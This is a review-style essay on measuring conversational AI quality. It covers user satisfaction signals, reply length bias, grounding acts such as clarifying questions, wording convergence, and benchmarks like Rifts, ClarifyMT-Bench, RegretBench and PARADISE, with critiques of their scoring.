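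A chat that uses only buttons shows why requirements are needed. Suppose two customers each tap "Track my parcel", select an order, read that it will arrive on Friday and tap "Done". One is delighted, and the other is furious because the company had promised Tuesday. If their logs are identical, any program that reads only the log must give them the same satisfaction score. If 70 of every 100 customers who follow this path are satisfied, the program can be right 70% of the time by always guessing "satisfied", but it cannot identify the other 30, even with a stronger language model.

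Still, measurement is sometimes possible when customers answer with buttons. If the chat ends with "Did this help?" and buttons for yes and no, one tap gives direct but crude evidence of satisfaction. A customer who returns to the menu four times and then taps "Speak to a person" also gives some indication of how the chat went. Adding a moving avatar would make the chat richer according to the table, but customers might not reveal anything more. People can keep their opinions to themselves even in long, free conversations, which may be partly why the judges that Züfle and colleagues tested did poorly when working from transcripts.

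A more precise requirement would be that satisfied and dissatisfied users leave different evidence in the log. The longer messages that users wrote after curious questions would help only if their content or style varied with satisfaction. It is therefore more urgent to find out which cues vary with satisfaction than to build a general scale of richness.

### Whether longer conversations are better for users

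People often prefer longer text, and LLM judges may do so even more strongly. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) compared spoken replies in multi-turn dialogues and measured a bias toward longer replies of 12.9% for people and 17.3% for LLM judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which a judge chose a winner, although the summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average.

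Some of this preference may be reasonable, because longer replies often contain more useful content. In 1,270 rated sessions with 29 users, *MemUse* (2026) found that reply length predicted satisfaction better than specific personal details or continuity with earlier sessions did. It also warns that length "backfires" when users return to earlier topics and get long, generic replies, but the published coefficients suggest a milder problem. The effect of length is 0.179 and shrinks by 0.067 for each standard deviation increase in continuity, so longer replies would still go with higher satisfaction unless continuity was extremely high.

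A user can be satisfied with an answer without understanding it. *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,718 moments when students were confused while using a tutor based on GPT-4o mini. After longer replies, students were less likely to show understanding and more likely to remain confused. They showed understanding more often after replies with analogies, comparisons or examples. Harder problems may have led to both longer replies and more confusion, and students who understood but moved on without saying so would not have been counted as understanding. Still, the results are a reason not to treat length as a sign of a good explanation.

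Long replies can also disrupt the conversation. In a study of health chats, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants said they valued longer, more comprehensive answers, but they often scanned them for the relevant parts. Only one of the ten participants directly answered the assistant's clarifying questions, and some had missed them because of where they appeared in the reply. In an earlier study, where people more often read the whole answer, nearly everyone replied to such questions.

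In finance conversations, *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) found no consistent link between the length of a reply and its difficulty, so shortening every answer would not solve the problem. Among hard-to-read replies, longer ones were associated with less misunderstanding, perhaps because they had room to explain their terms.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) therefore measures unnecessary length instead of total length. Its benchmark, YapBench, compares each reply with the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient, and includes only prompts for which a short answer is best. If the 12-word bus directions were the baseline, an 80-word reply would be 68 words too long. But each test has only one turn, so it cannot show whether extra words, such as the plug types for both Georgias, would save the user a follow-up question.

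## Alignment between speakers: checking and building shared understanding

An assistant can answer a follow-up question before its user has to ask it only if the two already understand each other well enough. Researchers have measured this understanding mainly by counting grounding acts, such as clarifying questions and acknowledgements, and by calculating how much the two speakers' wording converges.

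### Putting a model in a person's place

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people at the same points in the same conversations. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. Each time the supporter, teacher or persuader was about to speak, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in the model's messages and in the original human messages.

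They distinguish clarifying questions from follow-ups, which ask for more about something already understood. One test is to put "OK" in front of the question, which sounds natural with a follow-up ("OK, when do you fly?") but odd with a clarifying question ("OK, do you mean the country?").

The table gives the percentage of messages that contained each act, with people first and GPT-3.5 second.

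| Setting | Follow-up | Acknowledgement | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.9 / 1.1 | 3.1 / 0.0 |
| English lessons | 12.0 / 11.6 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 3.8 / 0.6 |
| Persuasion | 8.2 / 1.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 0.0 |

In the paper's headline result, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain grounding acts. This figure averages the decreases for the three acts, so clarifying questions count as much as follow-ups, although people rarely asked clarifying questions either. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-ups about as often as the teachers did. The paper calls the people "experts", but many were crowd workers playing a role.

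GPT-3.5 also used grounding acts at different points from people. In emotional support, its chance-corrected agreement with the human supporters was 0.12 for follow-ups, 0.03 for acknowledgements and zero for clarifying questions. Agreement between people was higher but only 0.30 to 0.48, so there is often no single right moment to ask. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask more, follow-ups rose to 42.3% of its messages, well above the human rate, but agreement reached only 0.26.

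Preference training, which teaches a model to write replies that raters favour, may be part of the cause. As Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on preference data, its agreement with people fell for all three acts. In that data, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. But the trained model used acknowledgements more often than before, so the training did not suppress every grounding act.

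### Labelling real conversations

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied recorded conversations and added acts that occur when something has gone wrong. The table applies its typology to the traveller who needs a plug adapter for Georgia.

| Group | Act | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing understanding | Next turn | Gives the expected reply | "You need type C or F." |
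| | Acknowledgement | Signals understanding, sometimes by repeating the request | "I can help you choose an adapter." |
| | Follow-up | Builds on the last turn by asking for more | "Will it work with my hairdryer?" |
| Disambiguating | Clarification | Checks or clears up a meaning | "Do you mean the country or the US state?" |
| | Overresponse | Gives more than the other person asked for | The adapter type, plus advice on visas and the weather |
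| Addressing a failure | Repair | Corrects the other person's misunderstanding | "I meant the country." |
| | Reformulation | Puts the same request in other words | "Which adapter fits sockets in the country of Georgia?" |
| | Restart | Repeats the request in a new session within 30 minutes | Opens a new chat and asks again |

Overresponse belongs with clarification because extra material can prevent a misunderstanding, though often inefficiently.

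The conversations came from WildChat (55,344), Microsoft's Bing Chat (13,100) and MultiWOZ (490). WildChat records people using ChatGPT, while in MultiWOZ a person played the assistant in tasks such as booking a restaurant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns.

To check the labels, three of the researchers labelled 108 messages themselves. They had often disagreed about clarifications and follow-ups, but after discussion their agreement reached a kappa of 0.71. GPT-4o-mini's average F1 score against their labels was 0.75. F1 combines the share of true cases a labeller finds with the share of its labels that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The score for clarifications was 0.67, but it was based on only seven examples, so it gives weak support to estimates of an act that occurs in a few percent of turns.

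### Who clarifies and who repairs

In the two sets of conversations with models, users clarified in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%. Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the models. These results compare users with assistants, though the paper's abstract presents them as a difference between humans and LLMs. The people who played assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns. Users have more reason to ask questions because they are the ones who want something. But roles alone probably don't explain the gap in follow-ups, since users in MultiWOZ asked only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants.

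Other differences between human and model assistants are clearer. Models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Users repaired or reformulated in about 23% of their turns with models and 7% with human assistants. Some of this gap may come from the tasks, since people ask ChatGPT for far more varied things than restaurant bookings. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) summarises research in which models rarely started repairs and usually left them to people.

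Early failures predicted later ones. In WildChat, the probability that a user's turn addressed a failure was 0.12 at the start of a conversation and 0.30 if the previous turn had addressed one. In Bing Chat, the probabilities were 0.08 and 0.32. This doesn't show that the first failure caused the second, because a user with a difficult request may need to correct the assistant twice even if it handles the first correction well. A better baseline would be users at the same stage of a conversation whose previous turn had not addressed a failure. Advancing acts also tended to follow one another, which suggests that some of the pattern comes from differences between users or tasks.

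### What the Rifts benchmark rewards

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues also built a benchmark, Rifts, to test whether models ask questions when they should. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict, from a user's message alone, what kind of turn the user would write next. This forecaster was only modestly accurate, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They kept the WildChat prompts with the most confident correct predictions and removed unsuitable ones, which left 1,740 prompts in four categories of similar size.

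The assistant should ask a follow-up question if the forecaster predicts that the user will advance the conversation, and ask for clarification if it predicts that the user will address a failure or disambiguate. If it predicts no grounding act, the assistant should do neither.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus all scored between 24.5% and 27.0%. They and the two Llama models tested almost never asked a question. On average, they were right on 96.1% of the prompts that needed no question and about 2% of those that did.

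The mix of prompts makes these scores hard to interpret. Of the 578 test prompts, 139 call for no question, so a program that never asks one would score 24.0%. A program that answered every prompt with "What do you mean?" would score 50.3%, because 291 prompts call for clarification. The paper's best result, 54.5%, was only about four points higher. It came from Llama-3.1-8B, using a forecaster that decided when to tell it to ask a question. But the researchers had trained that forecaster in the same way as the one that selected the test prompts, so the improvement partly reflects agreement between two similar forecasters.

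Many of the responses the benchmark counts as correct are also debatable. Its rule requires a clarifying question for "What causes tailbone pain?", but an assistant could list the common causes and then ask about a recent fall. *Generation Space Size* (2025) treats the "advancing" prompts as leading to a successful continuation of the conversation, and groups them with the prompts that need no grounding. If the "advancing" prompts needed no question, a program that never asked one would score 49.7% instead of 24.0%. The benchmark therefore shows that these models rarely asked questions, but it is weak evidence of how often they should have.

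Newer models also rarely ask clarifying questions. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* reports that over half of 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant lacked critical information. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a question in fewer than 11% of such cases. After further training, however, Qwen3.5-27B drew out missing information on more than 88% of deliberately vague requests without asking too much about complete ones.

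### Convergence in wording

Pickering and Garrod's interactive alignment account links shared wording to shared understanding, so researchers sometimes use wording as a proxy for understanding. A simple measure is the share of the different words in a reply that also appear in the message before it:

overlap = |R ∩ M| / |R|

R is the set of words in the reply, and M is the set of words in the message. Suppose the traveller, who is flying to Tbilisi, asks "Which plug adapter should I pack for Georgia?" One assistant answers "For Georgia, you should pack a type B plug adapter." Six of its ten words come from her message, so the overlap is 0.6, even though the answer is for the wrong Georgia. Another assistant asks "Are you visiting the country or the US state?" and scores zero because it repeats none of her words.

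*Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) used this kind of overlap to compare sixteen Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with people. Each model wrote new replies for one speaker in collections of everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. In 79% of the 48 combinations of model and collection, the model repeated significantly more of the previous speaker's wording than the original replies had. Models trained to follow instructions generally converged less than models without this training, but they repeated more names.

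Overlap can be high simply because both speakers use common words. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, therefore subtracts how often a speaker uses a feature anyway:

convergence = P(reply has the feature | message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

If 40% of an assistant's replies contain a negation, but 61% of its replies to messages with a negation do, its convergence score is 0.21, the difference between the two rates. In English WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models scored 0.068 on average for function words such as pronouns and articles, and users scored 0.035. For common nouns, the models scored 0.442 and users 0.141. The models also converged more than their users in the other seven languages tested. Users converged toward the models about as much as people converged toward each other in two collections of human conversations.

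The noun scores probably exaggerate how much the models imitate their users' style. If a user asks for a poem about a dog, a good reply will almost certainly contain the word "dog". Function words depend less on the topic, so they are better evidence of imitation, and the difference in function-word scores was much smaller.

Shared wording can be a poor measure of understanding, as an experiment with pictures of baskets shows. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had one partner describe 12 baskets so that the other could put them in the right order. Each pair repeated the task four times with the same baskets. The researchers measured how many of the content words in a description came from the previous round's description of the same basket.

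Pairs of people reused more than half of their words, shortened their descriptions, and improved their accuracy from 80% to over 90%. Pairs of GPT-5.2 models reused at least 60% of their words, but their accuracy fell from 92% to 77%. The model placing the baskets usually repeated the whole description back, whereas people wrote "ok" or "got it". When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy fell by about 15 points per round, partly because the model sometimes described them in the wrong order.

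Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed "no hint of any ability to build common ground". That conclusion is too strong, because they turned off the model's reasoning in the main experiment to keep its replies fast. In follow-up tests with reasoning on, pairs of models finished the last round with 92–100% accuracy, though each setting had at most two runs.

### Comparing a reply with a model answer

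Word overlap is also common in tests that compare a system's reply with one that a person wrote for the same point in the conversation. BLEU, ROUGE-L and word-level F1 all measure it. Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, show that these scores can be badly misleading. If the reference reply is "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year", changing "Yes" to "No" still gives a BLEU score of 89 out of 100, while a sensible reply in different words scores 3.

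Zhang and Traum re-examined LAPDOG, a system that plays a character and searches a collection of stories for extra material about that character. It sometimes retrieves stories that do not fit, such as one about an adult Disney employee when the character was a third grader. LAPDOG had beaten a version without stories on all three overlap scores, but its code had dropped some turns from the conversations and assigned others to the wrong speaker. When Zhang and Traum retrained both versions on the complete conversations, LAPDOG was ahead only on F1.

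Two people and two models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, then rated the replies in 20 conversations from 1 to 5. The people gave the original human replies an average of 3.85, the version without stories 2.83 and LAPDOG 2.45. The models' averages were 4.08, 2.60 and 2.40. The difference between LAPDOG and the version without stories was not significant.

The correlations between a person's ratings and a model's ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, while the two people's ratings correlated at 0.44. Every rater's correlations with the overlap scores were much lower, from −0.01 to 0.19. The agreement between people and models is moderate at best, though Zhang and Traum call it very high. It was also measured on only 20 conversations, and Traum was one of the two human raters. The evidence against the overlap scores is more convincing, because the Disney World example would be a problem in a sample of any size.

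### Whether assistants should converse like people

Some human habits, such as saying "uh huh", are less useful in a chat window. In speech, "uh huh" encourages the other person to continue, but a user who has just sent a complete message doesn't need encouragement. Acknowledgements matter more in emotional support. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues examined grounding acts that people used in emotional support conversations but GPT-3.5 omitted, and found that 44% were acknowledgements that would have shown empathy.

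It is unclear whether models acknowledge too little or too much. The 2023 study found fewer acknowledgements from GPT-3.5 than from people, while Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues argue that models produce too many and give users a false sense of being understood. Different definitions may explain much of this difference. The earlier study counted only messages that did nothing but acknowledge, while Rifts also counts phrases such as "I can help you with that" at the start of an answer.

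Models and people also differ in how much effort a task takes them. A speechwriter who needs an afternoon to write a draft should probably ask about the audience first. A model can write the draft in seconds, and the user may find it easier to correct than to answer five questions in advance. The principle of least collaborative effort then implies that the model should ask less often than a human speechwriter. This argument is weaker when an error is hard to spot, as it was for the traveller with the wrong adapter.

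Grounding acts can also make users too confident that an assistant has understood them. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people accepted 39% of faulty answers without changes when the assistant asked no clarifying questions, and asking them raised this to 52%. Counting clarifying questions would have given the assistant that asked them a better score, even though people were more likely to accept its mistakes.

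Measuring the result and the effort together avoids some of these problems. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) has pairs solve puzzles over repeated trials and tracks their accuracy and grounding acts. If two partners are building common ground, they should need fewer clarifications and repairs over time, without making more mistakes. The human pairs in the basket experiment improved similarly, using about 75 fewer words per round while their accuracy rose by four points. An assistant could do well on such a test without sounding like a person, but the test needs a task with a known right answer.

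## Scoring when to ask and when to answer: RegretBench

Researchers can use ambiguous factual questions to measure a conversation's result and its effort together, because they can list the possible meanings and the right answer for each. Earlier datasets tested single steps. Qulac (2019) and ClariQ (2020) tested whether a system could pick a good clarifying question. AmbigQA (2020) paired ambiguous questions with their possible readings and answers, and CLAMBER (2024) tested whether a model noticed an ambiguity and could ask about it. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) that a model can ask a reasonable question that doesn't help, or keep asking after the user's meaning is clear. Their benchmark, RegretBench, scores the whole conversation.

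### Choosing between a question and an answer

In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) mainly scored whether a model chose correctly between asking and answering, though they also had GPT-4.1 and people rate the quality of the models' questions. They collected 1,020 ambiguous requests, about 95% of them written by language models, and paired each with a clarifying question. A simulated user replied to each question in six ways, producing 6,120 conversations. The table shows the replies after a user asked for a three-day trip and the assistant asked about the destination, dates and budget.

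| User type | Reply | Correct next move |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Gives the city, dates and budget | Answer |
| Partial or vague | "Somewhere in Japan in early spring." | Ask |
| Off-focus | Asks whether Japan is safe | Ask |
| Contradictory | Wants a cheap trip, then a fancy one | Ask |
| Factually wrong | Wants to be near the Eiffel Tower in Kyoto | Ask |
| Refusal | Tells the assistant to just make the plan | Answer |

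RegretBench prompted models to answer clear requests, ask about unclear ones, and start with fixed words showing which they were doing. After the user's reply, Llama-3.1-70B chose correctly 77.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 74.8%, GPT-4.1 72.1% and o3 64.2%. Four of the six user types call for a question, so always asking would score about 67%, higher than o3.

Luo and colleagues conclude that models consistently ask too little. That fits the first turn, where every request was ambiguous and the only possible mistake was to answer. GPT-4.1 made that mistake 22% of the time. But after the user's reply, most of the ten models asked too much. On average, they failed to ask in about 22% of cases that called for a question, and asked unnecessarily in about 45% of cases that called for an answer. When users refused to give more details, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked again 85.5% of the time.

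Luo and colleagues also report that accuracy drops sharply as conversations continue. Much of the drop between the first and second turns seems to come from how they calculated accuracy. GPT-4.1 was right 77.7% of the time on the first turn and 72.1% on the second, but their comparison of turns gives 56.9% for the second. That is close to 77.7% of 72.1% (56.0%), as if a model got credit on the second turn only when it had also been right on the first.

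They then built a system that guesses which of the six types the user belongs to before choosing what to do. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 71.2% to 88.4%. This gain may overstate how much the system would help real users, because the user's type determines the correct choice in the test.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models ask about the ambiguities they can recognise. They gave ten older models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. The models answered each question in one test and said whether it was ambiguous in another. GPT-4.1 labelled 75.5% of the ambiguous questions correctly but asked for clarification on only 0.3% of them when answering. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked about the largest share of the ambiguous questions, 4.9%, but also about 5.4% of the clear ones. Giving the models relevant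 Wikipedia passages generally made their answers more accurate and their clarifying questions even rarer.

The models recognised ambiguity less well than the 75.5% suggests, because GPT-4.1 also labelled 51.8% of the clear questions as ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished the two groups, labelling 69.7% of the ambiguous questions and 68.2% of the clear ones as ambiguous. The prompt may have contributed by listing several ways a question can be ambiguous. Some of the dataset's labels are also doubtful. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked AmbigQA by hand in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* and found some of its supposed readings implausible.

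The low rate of asking also depends on the instructions. Su and Cardie told the models to answer, whereas Luo and colleagues let them choose between asking and answering, and GPT-4.1 then asked a question on 78% of first turns. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is not controlled, but the gap is too large to ignore. Models also rarely clarified in real chat logs, where nobody had offered them the choice.

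GPT-5-nano labelled the replies but had no category for answers that covered several readings. A reply that gave the plug types for both Georgias would have counted as a direct answer, even though it dealt with the ambiguity. Some labels were also inconsistent. About 7% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions met the definition of "only answered" but did not get that label. Even if all of those replies had contained clarifying questions, GPT-4.1 would have asked in fewer than one in ten cases.

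### How RegretBench scores a conversation

RegretBench gives each ambiguous question a list of possible meanings, called intents, and a list of the details that distinguish them. Two existing collections of ambiguous factual questions supplied 4,836 and 1,451 items, and product searches supplied another 377. Ta and colleagues kept only questions whose ambiguity a competent assistant could notice without seeing the list of intents. They dropped "What is Neymar known for?" because nearly everyone means the footballer, and kept "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?" because several forts have that name.

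Suppose the list for Fort Amsterdam contains the forts in New York, Ghana and Curaçao, and the hidden intent is the one in Ghana. The assistant sees only the user's question. If it asks "Which country is it in?", the benchmark maps this to the valid question about location, however the assistant words it. The simulated user replies "Ghana", and the benchmark updates its estimate of how likely each intent is. If the assistant instead asks "Are you interested in its history?", the benchmark marks the question as unsupported, because the answer would not distinguish the forts, and leaves the estimate unchanged.

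The conversation ends when the assistant answers, or when the benchmark forces an answer after five questions. Its reward is

R = U − λT − P

U is 1 if the final answer matches the hidden intent and 0 if it doesn't. T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the assistant produced, and λ is the amount deducted per token. P is the sum of the penalties for unsupported questions, questions asked after the meaning is clear, and failure to answer in time. The assistant also receives a penalty when the user's reply is uncertain, off-topic or contradictory.

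RegretBench then compares the assistant with a reference planner, a program that works directly with the list of intents and valid questions but does not know which intent is the hidden one:

regret = R(planner) − R(assistant)

normalised regret = regret / (R(planner) − R(best immediate answer))

The denominator is how much the planner gains by asking instead of answering at once, with a small minimum to avoid division by zero. Normalised regret is 0 for an assistant that matches the planner and 1 for one that does no better than the best immediate answer. It can exceed 1 if asking questions makes the assistant's score worse.

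The table shows how three assistants handle the Fort Amsterdam question. Ta and colleagues do not give λ or the individual penalties, so the table uses invented costs and penalties. The planner's reward is set at 0.99. The benchmark tries each intent equally often, so an assistant that always answers "New York" is right a third of the time.

| Assistant | Success | Token cost | Penalty | Reward | Regret | Normalised regret |
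|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "New York" at once | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Asks for the country, then answers | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Asks about history, then the country, then answers | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The last two assistants are equally accurate, but one wastes the user's time with an irrelevant question. Scoring only the final answer would not show this difference.

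### Equal success, unequal rewards

In the main test, GPT-5 Nano simulated a cooperative user, and each model went through every conversation three times. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right intent almost equally often, but their rewards differed widely.

| Model | Success | Questions per conversation | Token cost | Penalty | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.839 | 1.38 | 0.140 | 0.041 | 0.659 | 0.563 |
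| GPT-4.1 | 0.793 | 1.20 | 0.113 | 0.021 | 0.658 | 0.582 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 0.754 | 1.16 | 0.103 | 0.026 | 0.624 | 0.644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.775 | 1.63 | 0.139 | 0.071 | 0.565 | 0.745 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.795 | 2.14 | 0.219 | 0.137 | 0.439 | 0.972 |

Llama 4 Scout asked nearly one more question per conversation than GPT-4.1. Its extra tokens lowered its reward by 0.106 and its extra penalties by 0.116, which together account for the gap in reward between the two models. Its normalised regret of 0.972 means that, under the benchmark's scoring, it did hardly better than if it had guessed immediately. But it found the right intent about 80% of the time, so a user who cared mainly about getting the right answer would probably much prefer it to a model that guesses immediately.

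The results therefore depend heavily on the prices. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 tie at about 0.66. If λ were twice as high and the models behaved in the same way, their rewards would be

Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.839 − 2 × 0.140 − 0.041 ≈ 0.519

GPT-4.1: 0.793 − 2 × 0.113 − 0.021 ≈ 0.545

With half the original λ, Gemini would lead by 0.728 to 0.715. Which model ranks first on the benchmark's main score therefore depends on the λ that Ta and colleagues chose, and the paper does not test other values. The models might also behave differently if someone told them the penalties.

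Regret does not solve this problem, because the planner's reward uses the same penalties. It also adds little information beyond the reward. For nearly every model, reward and regret add up to between 0.995 and 0.998, so the planner almost always finds the right intent with almost no penalty. This is probably because it chooses from a list of valid questions and does not have to write sentences. An assistant that asked perfect questions in ordinary English would still have some regret. Ta and colleagues warn that regret measures performance relative to their planner, not to the best possible conversation.

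The token cost may not measure the user's effort either. K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, found the right intent 74% of the time but had a reward of about −4.2. It asked about four questions per conversation, and its token cost per message was more than ten times Llama 4 Scout's. If the count included reasoning that users never read, much of that cost reflected computing time rather than user effort. Also, the published reward does not equal success minus cost and penalty for five of the sixteen entries in the main comparison, including GPT 5.4 Nano and Nemotron 3 Super.

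Brief guidance in the prompt on when to ask slightly raised the reward of both Qwen 3.5 Flash, from 0.566 to 0.586, and Llama 4 Maverick, from 0.565 to 0.575. Prompting alone worked less well for Li and colleagues. It made their models either ask about every request or ask questions too vague to recover the missing information.

### Vague and contradictory users

Ta and colleagues also tested two models with less helpful simulated users. The vague user leaves out details or hesitates, and the contradictory user sometimes gives conflicting information.

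| Model | User | Success | Questions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Cooperative | 0.711 | 1.07 | 0.566 |
| | Vague | 0.671 | 1.98 | 0.433 |
| | Contradictory | 0.671 | 2.33 | 0.400 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Cooperative | 0.775 | 1.63 | 0.565 |
| | Vague | 0.774 | 2.03 | 0.529 |
| | Contradictory | 0.769 | 2.47 | 0.490 |

The two models tie with cooperative users, but Maverick performs much better with other users. It asks more questions from the start, which seems unnecessary when the user is cooperative. A developer who tested the models only with cooperative users would have no reason to prefer Maverick, although real users are often vague.

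Most of the lost reward comes from longer conversations rather than wrong answers. With the contradictory user, Qwen's reward fell by 0.165, of which only 0.040 came from lower success. Some of the rest is hard to blame on the assistant, because an unclear reply from the user triggers a penalty even if the question was excellent, and the sensible response is often to ask again, which uses more tokens. As with CURIO's reward, a fair comparison between assistants therefore requires the same users. These simulated users may not behave like real people.

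Product search was harder. Llama 4 Maverick did best of the three models tested, with a reward of 0.470, but its normalised regret was 0.993. Ta and colleagues describe this as the strongest balance between finding the right product and controlling cost. However, given the costs they assigned to questions, asking gained the model almost nothing over the best immediate recommendation. Qwen 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast had normalised regrets of 1.07 and 2.01, so both would have scored better by matching the best immediate recommendation.

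Ta and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Some of their intent lists may contain details that don't properly distinguish the intents, and the benchmark may mark a useful question as unsupported. Their strict filter may have removed subtle ambiguities, which are probably the ones assistants most often miss. They also write that high-stakes uses may call for extra confirmation, so developers may need different penalties for different applications.

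### Estimating the prices from users' satisfaction

An older method gets the prices from users. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, presented a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, which at the time did jobs such as reading out train times. It also subtracts costs from success:

performance = α N(κ) − Σ wᵢ N(cᵢ)

Here κ is task success, corrected for chance as agreement between raters is. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or repairs. N puts every measure on a common scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so researchers can compare seconds with numbers of repairs. The weights α and wᵢ come from a linear regression that predicts users' satisfaction from success and costs. If users who had to make many repairs are much less satisfied, repairs get a large weight.

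Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with two train-timetable systems. System A confirms each detail separately ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?"). System B slips its understanding into the next question ("At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?"), and the user objects if the city is wrong. Using invented data from 16 users, the regression gives

performance = 0.40 N(κ) − 0.78 N(repairs)

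The number of utterances drops out, partly because it correlates at 0.91 with the number of repairs. System A succeeds more often, with an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66 for System B, but its users make far more repairs. System A's performance score is −0.44 and System B's is 0.44, although the difference is not quite significant with so few users. System A would score higher only if success counted nearly three times as much as repairs. A developer who picked the weights by intuition could easily have judged either system better.

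This is an advantage over RegretBench, whose weights are not based on evidence about users. But PARADISE's weights apply only to the tasks and people in the study, and Walker and colleagues warn against applying them to other tasks. Someone buying a train ticket on a noisy platform may find repairs much more annoying than someone planning a holiday at home. The success measure also gives no extra credit for a better solution, such as an express train instead of a slow one. According to the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), people now use PARADISE much less because more sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it to assess effectively.

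Satisfaction is also a risky guide when users cannot easily see mistakes. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, clarifying questions made people more satisfied, but people also accepted more faulty answers and wrote fewer follow-up requests. In a pilot with 21 people, only six noticed that a recommendation broke a stated requirement, and only one noticed a factual error. A PARADISE-style regression could count the clarifying questions as beneficial and the drop in follow-up requests as greater efficiency. Only the measure of task success could reveal the harm, and the regression would give that measure too little weight if users were satisfied because they hadn't noticed the mistakes.

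### Who should set the price of a question

Developers do not have to build one fixed price into an assistant. Berant and colleagues include the prices in the prompt and train the assistant to adjust to them. Its reward is

R = accuracy − α × questions − β × words in the final answer

Accuracy is the overlap between the user's final answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The assistant may guess, ask a question or cover several meanings in one answer. Asking is worthwhile if the expected gain in accuracy exceeds α, and covering several meanings is worthwhile if the expected gain exceeds β times the number of extra words.

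For the traveller who needs an adapter for Georgia, the answer that covers both places is ten words longer than "Type C or F". If the penalty is 2 points for a question (α) and 0.1 for each extra word (β), the longer answer loses 1 point and a question loses 2, so the assistant should cover both places. If she is listening while driving, long answers are more of a nuisance, so β should be higher. At 0.7, the longer answer loses 7 points, and the assistant should ask.

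Prompting alone did not get Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, to account for the penalties on questions and words. On AmbigQA, it asked more questions as the penalty for asking rose. After training on its own most successful conversations with a simulated user, it asked fewer questions when that penalty was high and gave shorter answers when the penalty on words was high. It also adjusted sensibly to penalties it had not seen in training. On ambiguous questions, its average reward rose from −34.5 to 6.6. Always guessing would have earned 1.3, so most of that improvement came from avoiding heavily penalized questions and long answers. Berant and colleagues leave it to future work to infer the right penalties from users' preferences or feedback.

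Whether an assistant should ask a question depends as much on the harm of a wrong answer as on the penalty for asking. RegretBench deducts 1 point for every wrong answer, whatever its consequences. Suppose asking a question loses 0.1 points and would remove a 5% chance of misunderstanding the user. The expected loss from answering immediately is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so the assistant should answer. But if the user is asking about a drug dose, and a wrong dose is 20 times as bad, the expected loss is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the assistant should ask.

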